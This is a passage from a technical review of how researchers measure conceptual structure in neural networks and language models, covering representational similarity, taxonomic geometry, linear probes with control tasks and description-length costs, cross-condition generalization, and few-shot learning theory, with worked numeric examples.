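They applied this to the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that models of different kinds converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve. Using 1,024 images with matching texts, they compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability was 0.86. Calibration cut this to 0.45 and removed the upward trend with model size. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85 after calibration.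 Better models therefore seem to agree more about which things are close together, but not about how far apart things are. This is a fairly weak kind of agreement, since spaces A and B share it but support different inferences.

### Concepts built from descriptions

A word such as "bat" can stand for more than one concept, so its vector may mix several meanings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using a *reverse dictionary* task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supplies the word, here "moon". The paper's main data came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects, and its main model was LLaMA3-70B, an open model from 2024.

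Each prompt contained some worked examples, each consisting of a description, an arrow and a word, followed by a new description and an arrow. The researchers recorded the hidden state in the second-to-last layer at the final arrow, when the model had processed the whole description but had not yet produced a word.

With one example in the prompt, the model gave the right word for 79.5% of the objects. With 24 examples it reached 89.5%, and adding more helped little. To test whether the model was just copying from the prompt, the researchers included the description in question among the examples but paired it with a wrong answer, such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word.

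The distances also became more stable as the number of examples in the prompt increased. Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare each set of hidden states with the set from prompts containing 120 examples. The correlation rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. They conclude that the model settles on a structure that does not depend on the context. Most research on concept geometry treats concepts as static, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), so this study is a useful addition.

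Some of this stability may arise simply because the hidden state is so close to the output that it must largely reflect the word the model is about to produce. Two prompts that lead to the same words should therefore give similar hidden states, whatever happens in earlier layers. This would also help explain why stability and accuracy rose together so closely, with a rank correlation of 0.976.

Human similarity ratings provide more independent evidence. SimLex-999 contains 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. Clothes and closets, for example, are associated but not similar. LLaMA3-70B's similarities had a rank correlation of 0.776 with these ratings. FastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, reached 0.464, and vectors for separate dictionary senses reached 0.513.

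The comparison is a little unfair to FastText, because the language model received a definition of each concept and FastText had only the word. The advantage also disappeared on MTurk-771, where people rated how *related* two words are: LLaMA3-70B scored 0.755 and FastText 0.753. So the newer model was better at telling similarity from association. That distinction matters for inference because a fact about one kind of coat probably applies to another kind, but probably not to a coat hanger.

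Three further tests used the same approach:

- In an odd-one-out task, people saw pictures of three objects and chose the one that didn't belong. The model's distances predicted 52.4% of the choices, against 43.5% for FastText. Guessing would get 33.3%, and the noise ceiling was 67.7%. The model did worst when people seemed to rely on colour or texture.
- The researchers assigned each object to the category with the nearest average vector, leaving that object out of the average. This was right for 90.6% of 962 objects in 23 categories, against 77.9% for FastText.
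- The model's vectors helped to predict the brain activity of three people who looked at pictures of the objects. Vectors derived from human similarity judgements explained more of the activity in early visual areas.

Text may describe some perceptual qualities poorly, which would explain the weakness on colour and texture. Overall, these results are good evidence that the model links concepts, but they don't show that it relies on the same structure in ordinary use, and Xu and colleagues say it may not.

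### Could scale explain the link with reasoning?

Xu and colleagues also compared 67 open models. Those whose distances agreed more closely with LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on multiple-choice tests of language understanding and reasoning. The rank correlation was 0.831 for the average score and between 0.693 and 0.856 for individual tests. A good conceptual structure might help a model reason, but the correlation might also reflect model size and training data. Larger models with more training data usually do better on such tests, and LLaMA3-70B was the largest model in the group and one of those with the most training data.

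There is good reason to suspect that scale explains much of the result. Accuracy on the reverse dictionary task correlated more strongly with model size (rank correlation 0.915) than with agreement with LLaMA3-70B (0.870). Agreement also tended to rise with a combined index of model size and training data. About half of the 67 models were training snapshots of just three models, and snapshots of the same model differ mainly in how much text it had processed.

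Training alone can improve this kind of structure. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared 57 snapshots of OLMo-7B, a model from one of the same families, taken during training. They grouped words by their hidden states and measured how well the groups matched human categories, using a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score rose from almost 0 to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

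A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly two quantities go together once we allow for a third. Let A be agreement with LLaMA3-70B, P performance and S scale:

r(A, P given S) = [r(A,P) − r(A,S) × r(P,S)] / √[(1 − r(A,S)²)(1 − r(P,S)²)]

The correlation between agreement and performance, r(A,P), is 0.831. If scale had a correlation of 0.8 with both, the partial correlation would be 0.53, which is still substantial. If both correlations were 0.9, it would be only 0.11. Xu and colleagues report no analysis that holds scale constant, so their result is compatible with either. The difference between 0.8 and 0.9 would be hard to estimate from a sample in which so many members are versions of the same model.

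Qwen2-0.5B is an exception that suggests training data isn't enough by itself. It had very little capacity but an unusually large amount of training data, and it agreed poorly with LLaMA3-70B. The main result is less likely to be an artefact of the measure, because the researchers always used the second-to-last layer instead of searching for the best match.

Even if scale drives both agreement and performance, it could improve reasoning by improving conceptual structure. Controlling for scale would then hide a real effect. A correlation across models can't settle this. A much more direct test would be to change the structure inside one model while keeping its size and training the same.

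### What a single distance leaves out

Opposites such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, so methods that learn from text often place them close together. This is partly right, since both words describe temperature, but many facts about hot things are false of cold things. Distance shows that two concepts are related but not how they are related, which we need to know for inference.

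A direction can hold some of the missing information. In another test, Xu and colleagues subtracted the vector for "ant" from the vector for "whale" to get a direction for animal size, then ordered other animals along it. They did this for 52 category-feature pairs, such as animals and speed. The median rank correlation with people's ratings was 0.817, and it was still 0.795 after they removed the two extreme examples used to define each direction. However, they computed these vectors while the prompt asked for a rating of the same feature. The result therefore shows that the model can arrange animals by size when prompted about size, but not that one fixed space contains a direction for size.

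Distance is also symmetric, and people's judgements of similarity often are not. In a well-known paper from 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. He proposed that people compare lists of features:

similarity of a to b = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A and B are the sets of features of a and b, and f measures how much a set of features counts. The first term adds to similarity for shared features, and the others subtract from it for features that only one of the two has. If α is larger than β, features that only a has reduce similarity more than features that only b has. People could think of many features peculiar to China, so they judged China less similar to North Korea than North Korea to China. An ordinary distance is the same in both directions, so it can't reproduce this pattern.

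Researchers can represent an asymmetric relation with a *map*, which turns one vector into another and, like inference, has a direction. According to Nava and Wyart's *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used linear maps to predict the hidden state of a general concept from that of a more specific one.

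### Taxonomies as directions and regions

A taxonomy shows that robins and penguins are both birds and that all birds are animals, which similarity alone doesn't show. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry for these relationships. In it, a single feature, such as being an animal, corresponds to a vector, and a set of categories corresponds to a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a pyramid.

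The proposal predicts that changing "bird" to "fish" will change which kind of animal the model represents, but not whether it represents an animal. The step from "animal" to "bird" should therefore be at right angles to the vector for "animal". For example, if "animal" is (2,0,0) and "bird" is (2,1,0), the step is (0,1,0) and its cosine with "animal" is 0. Park and colleagues reported support for their account in Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy.

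*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these results are trivially true in spaces with many dimensions. Random groups of unrelated words form the same kinds of shapes as real categories, and untrained random vectors show the same geometry as trained ones. The main cause seems to be *whitening*, a transformation that Park and colleagues applied first. It rescales the space so that every direction has the same spread, which, with thousands of dimensions, leaves almost all vectors nearly at right angles to each other.

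Nava and Wyart provide better evidence of a real effect. In Gemma 2B, they measured the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the step from parent to child. It was close to 0 for true parents but far from 0 for randomly chosen ones. This control doesn't fully answer the objection. The vector for "animal" comes from words for various animals, including birds, so it shares data with the vector for "bird". A random parent usually shares no such data, and we would expect a different result for that reason alone. For example, if "bird" is (2,1,0) and an unrelated concept "tool" is (0,0,2), the step from "tool" to "bird" is (2,1,−2), which has a cosine of −0.67 with "tool".

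Their main test avoids this problem because it uses individual words. They started from the observation that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. They wrote d for the number of steps between two words in the tree, and found that the average strength of this association falls roughly exponentially:

f(d) = α e^(−βd)

In their example, a tree of organisms, β is about 1.2. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal". "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart, so the formula makes their association about 12 times weaker than that of "bird" and "fish".

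Nava and Wyart proved that in an idealised tree this pattern fixes the order of the main directions of variation. The first direction mostly reflects how general a word is. The next separates the largest branches, here animals from plants, and later directions separate birds from fish and trees from flowers. Broad divisions come first because they involve more words. Nava and Wyart then sampled many small trees from WordNet and found that word vectors matched the prediction well, and much better than when the labels were shuffled. This held for both word2vec, an older set of word vectors, and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible output words.

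Taxonomies appear in these spaces, but a model could get them from which words occur together, without learning a separate mechanism for reasoning about categories. Finding a tree in the space is therefore weak evidence that the model can reason with the tree, though later layers could still rely on the geometry. The theory leaves out words with several meanings, and it covers Gemma's output vectors only by analogy, because it was built for simpler word vectors.

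A category can also be described as a region, which should be convex if Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces applies. Tětková and colleagues tested the points between members of a category in networks for images, text, audio and other data. They found that categories were approximately convex for all these types of data, and usually more so after further training on those categories.

Xu and colleagues' categorisation result also suggests that concepts occupy convex regions, because their nearest-average rule is a version of the prototype rule, which produces such regions. The argument is only approximate, since they measured similarity by rank correlation rather than straight-line distance. Convexity also doesn't establish that a concept's typical members lie near the centre of its region and its unusual ones near the edge.

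### Do models and people divide things up in the same way?

Shani and colleagues tested the boundaries and internal structure of categories. They assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. They then grouped word vectors from more than 40 models using k-means, a standard method that clusters points around a set number of centres.

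All the models agreed with human categories better than chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Larger models did not always agree more. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

Most of the models, however, captured typicality poorly. For each item, the researchers computed the cosine between its vector and the vector for its category, such as "robin" and "bird". At the input layer, these cosines had a rank correlation with people's typicality ratings of below 0.15 for most models that generate text, and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated categories best tended to do even worse on typicality.

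This does not necessarily contradict the strong results that Xu and colleagues obtained, because the two studies examined different vectors. Input vectors represent a word before the model has processed it, whereas Xu and colleagues took theirs after the model had processed a full description and several examples. The phrase "the model's concept of a robin" could refer to either kind of vector.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress categories more aggressively than people do. They add up two costs:

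cost = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c] + β × spread

N is the number of items and n_c is the number in group c. The term in brackets is the number of bits of information that an item's group gives about which item it is. For example, eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The spread is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group. The models' groups had a lower cost than human categories for every number of groups tested. The researchers suggest that people accept less compact categories because they support more flexible reasoning.

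That may be true, but the comparison is a poor test of it. Human categories come without coordinates, so their spread has to be measured in some model's space. The k-means method chooses its groups to reduce squared distances in that space, so categories that people developed for other purposes are unlikely to be as compact. The cost also had no clear relationship with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The weak match on typicality is more informative.

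### Faults in the measures

Cosine can give too much weight to a few large coordinates. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996, although their last three coordinates run in opposite orders. Ranking the coordinates within each vector and correlating the ranks gives 0.2. Xu and colleagues chose rank correlation partly for this reason, and it improved LLaMA3-70B's match with SimLex-999 from 0.705 to 0.771 when the prompt contained 48 examples. The choice made little difference for older word vectors. Whitening also stops a few directions from dominating, but it can create new regularities, as the dispute over taxonomies shows. Anyone who uses it should apply the same steps to random vectors as a control.

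RSA can also pick up similarities in the inputs that are unrelated to the concepts. Dictionary definitions of two birds probably share several words, which alone could make their hidden states similar. Xu and colleagues' results give some reason for concern. When they completely scrambled the word order of the descriptions, LLaMA3-70B still gave the right answer 77.5% of the time, so it could often answer correctly from the individual words alone. Gröger and colleagues cite a method that uses regression to remove the effects of shared inputs. Here, one could record how much wording each pair of descriptions shares in a third table and compute a partial correlation with wording in place of scale. This works only for confounds the researcher has thought of.

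A more serious problem is that distance depends on how much a feature varies, which may have little to do with how much it matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment from an earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), in which a small network learned to report two independent features of its input. A weighted sum could compute the easy feature, while the hard one was a complicated non-linear function. The network learned both perfectly, including on new cases. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one for only about 5%. Average squared distance divides in the same proportions, so the easy feature contributed roughly ten times as much to it.

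This can make comparisons between models badly misleading. In RSA, a network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task didn't look especially similar to one another. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on easy tasks more than they resembled each other.

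The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. A complicated function can also be represented in more ways than a simple one. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on" by drawing its internal boundaries in several places, and each choice produces a different pattern of distances. Two networks can therefore do the same thing equally well and still get a low similarity score. This also complicates noise ceilings, because some of the disagreement between two people's brain recordings may be a real difference in how their brains compute, not noise.

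Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a better measure would solve the problem. Cosine gave similar results in their experiments. Giving every direction equal weight would remove the bias towards easy features, but it would also amplify noise, since most directions in a large network have no effect on its behaviour. Interventions help confirm what a feature does, but researchers usually choose where to intervene by looking for strong signals, so they can miss the same features again. Lampinen and colleagues recommend first describing as much of a system's behaviour as possible and then looking for the internal states behind each part of it. In the two-feature network, this would quickly reveal the omission, because the easy feature cannot explain the correct answers about the hard one.

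## Probes: what can be read out, and does the readout transfer?

A distance combines every feature of two concepts into one number, so a large but unimportant feature can hide a small but important one. A probe tests for one property at a time. To find out whether hidden states distinguish land animals from sea animals, researchers can train a small model to tell them apart using the hidden states for some animals, then test it on others.

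The usual choice is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

The probe predicts "sea" if the score is above a threshold and "land" otherwise. To train it, a researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records the hidden states at one layer and sets some aside for testing. They then adjust the probe's weights and threshold to fit the remaining labels, keeping the network's weights fixed. The probe's accuracy is the share of the set-aside examples it gets right. If the property is a quantity, such as a date, the score itself is the prediction. Researchers then usually report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

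According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes to study image classifiers. Researchers have since trained probes for many properties, including parts of speech, the truth of a statement and the position in a board game. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many rarely active features, don't consistently outperform linear probes.

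### When the probe does the work

A probe can be highly accurate even if the network has not organised its hidden states around the property. A hidden state that preserves the whole input contains everything that can be worked out from that input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a large enough probe, with enough training data, could learn any task from such a state.

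They proposed a check that uses random labels. In their main task, a probe predicts which of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, applies to each word in a sentence. In the matching *control task*, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it everywhere, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Grammar is no help here, and the probe has to memorise the words one by one. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

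selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang applied this to the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the largest memorised random tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

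*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on random labels may depend on the representation as well as the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite conclusion. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe's results, but it doesn't prove that the accuracy came from the probe alone.

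*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard answer to this problem. A control task's random labels need to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about, which is not always word identity. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with early states than with late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outscored the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

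We can also work out how much a probe could possibly memorise. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) derives a limit for yes-or-no labels that are equally common and unrelated to anything in the network. If the probe's weights can store P bits and there are N training examples, the argument implies that its training accuracy a must roughly satisfy

1 − h(a) ≤ P/N, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

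A probe that can store 1,000 bits could memorise 1,000 random labels perfectly, but with 100,000 random labels it couldn't exceed about 56% accuracy. So a high score on a very large training set rules out pure memorising. The probe could still score well because the label is easy to work out from the input words, which would make the network's later layers irrelevant.

### The cost in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is zero if the probe is certain and right, and one bit if p is ½.

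Bob also needs the probe. One option is to add the cost of sending its weights, which gives the same kind of sum that Freeborn uses to measure understanding: the length of the rule plus the length of whatever the rule leaves unexplained. The other option, the *online code*, avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is

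L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the next block.

For example, a probe can be used to encode land/sea labels for eight animals. The first two labels take one bit each. If the probe then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two animals and 0.95 for each of the last four, the next two labels take about 0.64 bits together and the last four about 0.30. The total is 2.9 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe. A probe that needed many more examples to reach the same final accuracy would have a longer code.

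Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large non-linear probe. On ELMo's input vectors, it scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. The code lengths, including the bits needed to send the probe's weights, were 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. At the next layer they were 85 and 470, compared with about 5,100 for sending the tags without a probe. For the input vectors, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

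### Untrained networks and maps of the world

Another control keeps the real labels and changes the network. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the later weights with random ones. In a second set of tagging tests, a probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors alone, 95.7% after the random layers and 97.8% after the trained layers. Random layers help because they mix in information from neighbouring words, which a probe can use even when the mixing is haphazard. Training mattered more for identifying types of phrase, where the three scores were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%.

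This baseline matters for one of the best-known probing results. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2 models and found that the probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places and the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. This result alone doesn't show that the models had built a map and a timeline, because a place name often contains clues to its location, such as "San" or "-grad", and the input vectors already reflect which names occur together in text.

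*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeated the test for places on a much smaller model, pythia-160m, and compared it with versions whose layers had random weights. A linear probe still had an R² of about 0.38 at the last random layer. The trained layers did better, and at the last layer the gap was about 25 times the spread expected from random networks. This shows that training improved the readout, but not that it improved it by much, because a small gap can be many times a very small spread.

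Earlier work on geography had already compared probes with controls. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trained each probe again on shuffled values and reported

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the shuffled task)

If a probe's predictions were wrong by 500 km on average and the shuffled version's by 2,000 km, the error reduction would be 0.75.

A map should also work for places that weren't used to align it with real coordinates. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a probe without any places from a given country, it located that country's places less accurately, but still better than chance. Leaving out scattered towns is a much easier test, because the probe can rely on nearby towns.

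### Testing a probe on new conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defines cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) as a linear probe's accuracy in conditions it was not trained on, averaged over the possible choices of training conditions. An ordinary test also uses new examples, but from the same conditions as the training data.

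The four animals in spaces A and B show how different the results can be. In both spaces, the robin is at (0,0,0) and the penguin is at (0,2,1). In space A, the mouse is at (3,0,0) and the seal is at (3,2,1), but in space B, the mouse is at (3,2,0) and the seal is at (3,0,1).

In both spaces, the third number is 0 for land animals and 1 for sea animals. A probe with weights (0,0,1) and a threshold of 0.5 therefore classifies all four animals correctly in either space, so the property is equally decodable by the usual standard.

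Suppose we train the probe only on the robin and the penguin. The natural boundary lies halfway between them, perpendicular to the line joining them. This gives weights of (0,2,1) and a threshold of 2.5, with the robin scoring 0 and the penguin scoring 5. In space A, the mouse scores 0 and the seal scores 5, so the probe classifies both correctly. In space B, the mouse scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the seal scores 1, so it gets both wrong. Training on the mammals and testing on the birds gives the same pattern, so with birds and mammals as the conditions, CCGP is 1 in space A and 0 in space B.

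The parallelism score, or PS, explains why. It compares the steps that lead from land to sea in different conditions:

PS = cosine(penguin − robin, seal − mouse)

In space A both steps are (0,2,1), so the score is 1. In space B they are (0,2,1) and (0,−2,1), so the score is (−4 + 1)/5 = −0.6, and a rule learned from birds largely reverses for mammals. Bernardi and colleagues try every way of pairing the points and report the highest score. Pairing the robin with the seal and the mouse with the penguin gives lower values in both spaces, so the scores stay at 1 and −0.6.

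CCGP is more sensitive to the choice of conditions. If we train the probe on the robin and the seal, it fails on the other two animals even in space A. The robin and the seal differ in class as well as habitat, and the step between classes is longer than the step between habitats (3 versus 2.24), so the probe mostly picks up class. Averaged over all four ways of choosing one land and one sea animal for training, CCGP falls to 0.5 in A and stays at 0 in B. Anyone reporting CCGP should therefore say which conditions they held out.

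One advantage of space B is that a linear probe can use its second number to separate the robin and seal from the penguin and mouse, which no linear probe can do in space A. Bernardi and colleagues call the average accuracy of linear probes over all divisions into two equal groups the *shattering dimensionality*. A space with a high value allows many different classifications, which is useful if a later task needs an unusual one. High values often come with lower CCGP, but some arrangements score well on both.

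The same contrast appears in real data. Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in three brain areas of monkeys that had learned when to release a button in response to each of four images. The rules for all four changed together, without warning, every 50 to 70 trials. After experiencing the change with one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they hadn't yet seen under the new rules. In one area, shortly after an image appeared, a linear probe decoded which set of rules was in force with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In another area, just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90% and CCGP was about 80%.

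CCGP was also lower when the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by 0.069 and 0.065 in the other two areas. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, nearly as much as CCGP in two of the three areas, but its estimates were much noisier and the drops were not statistically significant. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two measures on this basis. The data link CCGP to behaviour, but they don't show that ordinary accuracy lacks the same link.

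Their simulation is more convincing on this point. They trained a small network on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear probe could read out all of them with high accuracy, but CCGP was above chance only for the two that the network had learned to report. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) apply both measures to language models on a similar task with hidden rule changes.

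### Do truth probes detect truth?

Transfer matters most when researchers want to rely on a probe in situations they can't label. A probe that could tell whether a model represents a statement as true would be very useful, but only if it worked on statements unlike its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's finding that early truth probes failed on simple negations. A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" might have learned that the two names often occur together, which wouldn't help it classify "Paris is not in France". The 2026 paper therefore prioritizes performance on new kinds of data.

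Recent results on transfer are mixed:

- *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had dissimilar directions and didn't transfer well.
- *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a probe that did transfer between statements about city locations, medical treatments and definitions of words. It generally worked better on models trained for chat.
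- *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate a model's confidence. They held up reasonably well on new data from the same domain, but not consistently when moved from factual questions to mathematics.
- *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to judge language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on collections of texts that weren't used in training.

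The first two results conflict less than they seem to, because different topics can share a way of stating facts even if different tasks may share very little. Dissimilar probe directions are also weak evidence against a common direction, since a high-dimensional space often has many directions that separate the training examples. A better test is to train one probe on several tasks and evaluate it on a task it wasn't trained on.

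Transfer tests can also undermine conclusions about which model represents a property best. In the proficiency study, the middle layers of larger models looked best when the training and test texts came from the same source. On texts from new sources, accuracy fell and the leading model changed irregularly from layer to layer, so the results didn't show which model represented proficiency best.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* sets criteria for probes that cover accuracy, selectivity, generalization, and the effects of intervening on the model. This standard is sensible because a probe can transfer perfectly while reading information that the model never uses.

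### Relations as maps

Most probes ask whether one thing has a property, but much of what we know concerns relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether language models compute some relations in a nearly linear way. For each relation, they approximated the model's step from a subject's hidden state s to the hidden state o that produces the answer:

o ≈ Ws + b

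Here W is a matrix and b is a vector. If W left s unchanged, the map would just add b, like the step from "man" to "woman". A general matrix can also rotate and stretch the space, so it can represent relations where the step differs from pair to pair.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from how small changes in s affect o inside the model, averaged over a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe is trained to produce correct answers. They then tested W on other subjects. For about half of the 47 relations they tried in GPT-J, it reproduced the model's own answer for most subjects. This is stronger evidence about the model than high accuracy from a trained map would be, because W had little opportunity to learn the relation itself. Since W worked for only about half of the relations, there is no general answer to whether the model represents relations linearly, as Lee and colleagues' contrast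 between capitals and chief executives also suggests.

### Codes that a linear probe misses

A linear probe may score low even when the information is present, because the information may be in a form that the probe can't read. If we remove the third number from space B, the robin is at (0,0), the mouse at (3,2), the penguin at (0,2) and the seal at (3,0). The land animals are now at two opposite corners of a rectangle and the sea animals at the other two, so no straight line separates the groups. But an animal lives in the sea if exactly one of its two numbers is above 1, and a small non-linear probe could learn this simple rule.

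Circular codes can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal steps around a perfect circle, close to what researchers found in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. If we number the days from 1 to 7 and fit the best linear probe, it gives these predictions:

| Day | True number | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 3.00 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1.75 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 2.20 |
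| Thursday | 4 | 4.00 |
| Friday | 5 | 5.80 |
| Saturday | 6 | 6.25 |
| Sunday | 7 | 5.00 |

The model represents the order of the days perfectly, but R² is only 0.66 because the probe's target values put Sunday and Monday far apart. A researcher who saw only this score might conclude that the model represents the order roughly and with noise. If the researcher instead gives each day an angle and trains one linear probe to predict its cosine and another to predict its sine, both probes have an R² of 1. However, the researcher has to suspect that the days are arranged in a circle before trying this.

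More flexible probes would find such codes without guessing their shape, but they can also memorise more and compute more of the answer themselves. Control tasks and description length help manage this trade-off. Testing transfer to new conditions also helps, since memorised training examples are no use there.

### Why a few examples can be enough

If a space supports inference well, a few examples of a new concept should be enough to recognise others. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out which geometrical properties make this possible. They treat all the examples of a concept as a cloud of points. A simple learner averages m examples from each of two clouds and assigns a new point to the nearer average. This rule, which we used for the robin and the penguin, is a linear probe whose weights are the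 difference between the averages.

For new examples of concept a, with b as the alternative, the main terms of their formula are

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D × m) + O_b/m + O_a]

SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. The predicted error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds it, so an SNR of 1 means an error of 16% and an SNR of 2 means 2.3%. The terms are:

- S, the *signal*, is the squared distance between the clouds' centres, divided by R_a².
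- R_a² and R_b² are the average squared distances from the examples to the centres of their own clouds. If a is more spread out than b, the second term is negative and the error for a rises.
- D is the effective number of directions in which cloud a varies. If the variances in separate directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, D = (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ². Equal variance in 100 directions gives 100, and variance in a single direction gives 1.
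- O_a and O_b measure how far each cloud spreads along the line between the centres. Extra examples don't remove O_a, because it comes from variation in the new point itself.

Suppose the clouds are equally large and have no overlap of this last kind, and S is 0.4. With one example of each concept and D = 25, the SNR is ½ × 0.4 × 5 = 1. Using four examples of each, or one example of each with D = 100, would double it to 2. More dimensions help because they make distances between random points more uniform, so an unusual training example does less harm.

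The theory's signal also differs between our two toy spaces. If we treat the land animals as one cloud and the sea animals as the other, the signal is 5/2.25 (about 2.2) in space A and 1/3.25 (about 0.31) in space B. A probe trained on all four animals scores perfectly in both spaces, but the groups are much further apart in A relative to their spread.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 categories, using 1,000 new categories such as coatis and numbats. For pairs of new categories, the nearest-average rule was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each and 98.6% with five. With an untrained network or raw pixels, accuracy was about 50% to 65%. The formula predicted errors for individual pairs well, including some cases where the rule misclassified one category much more often than the other. With one example each of two flowers,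 accuracy was 87% on prairie gentians but 44% on plumbago.

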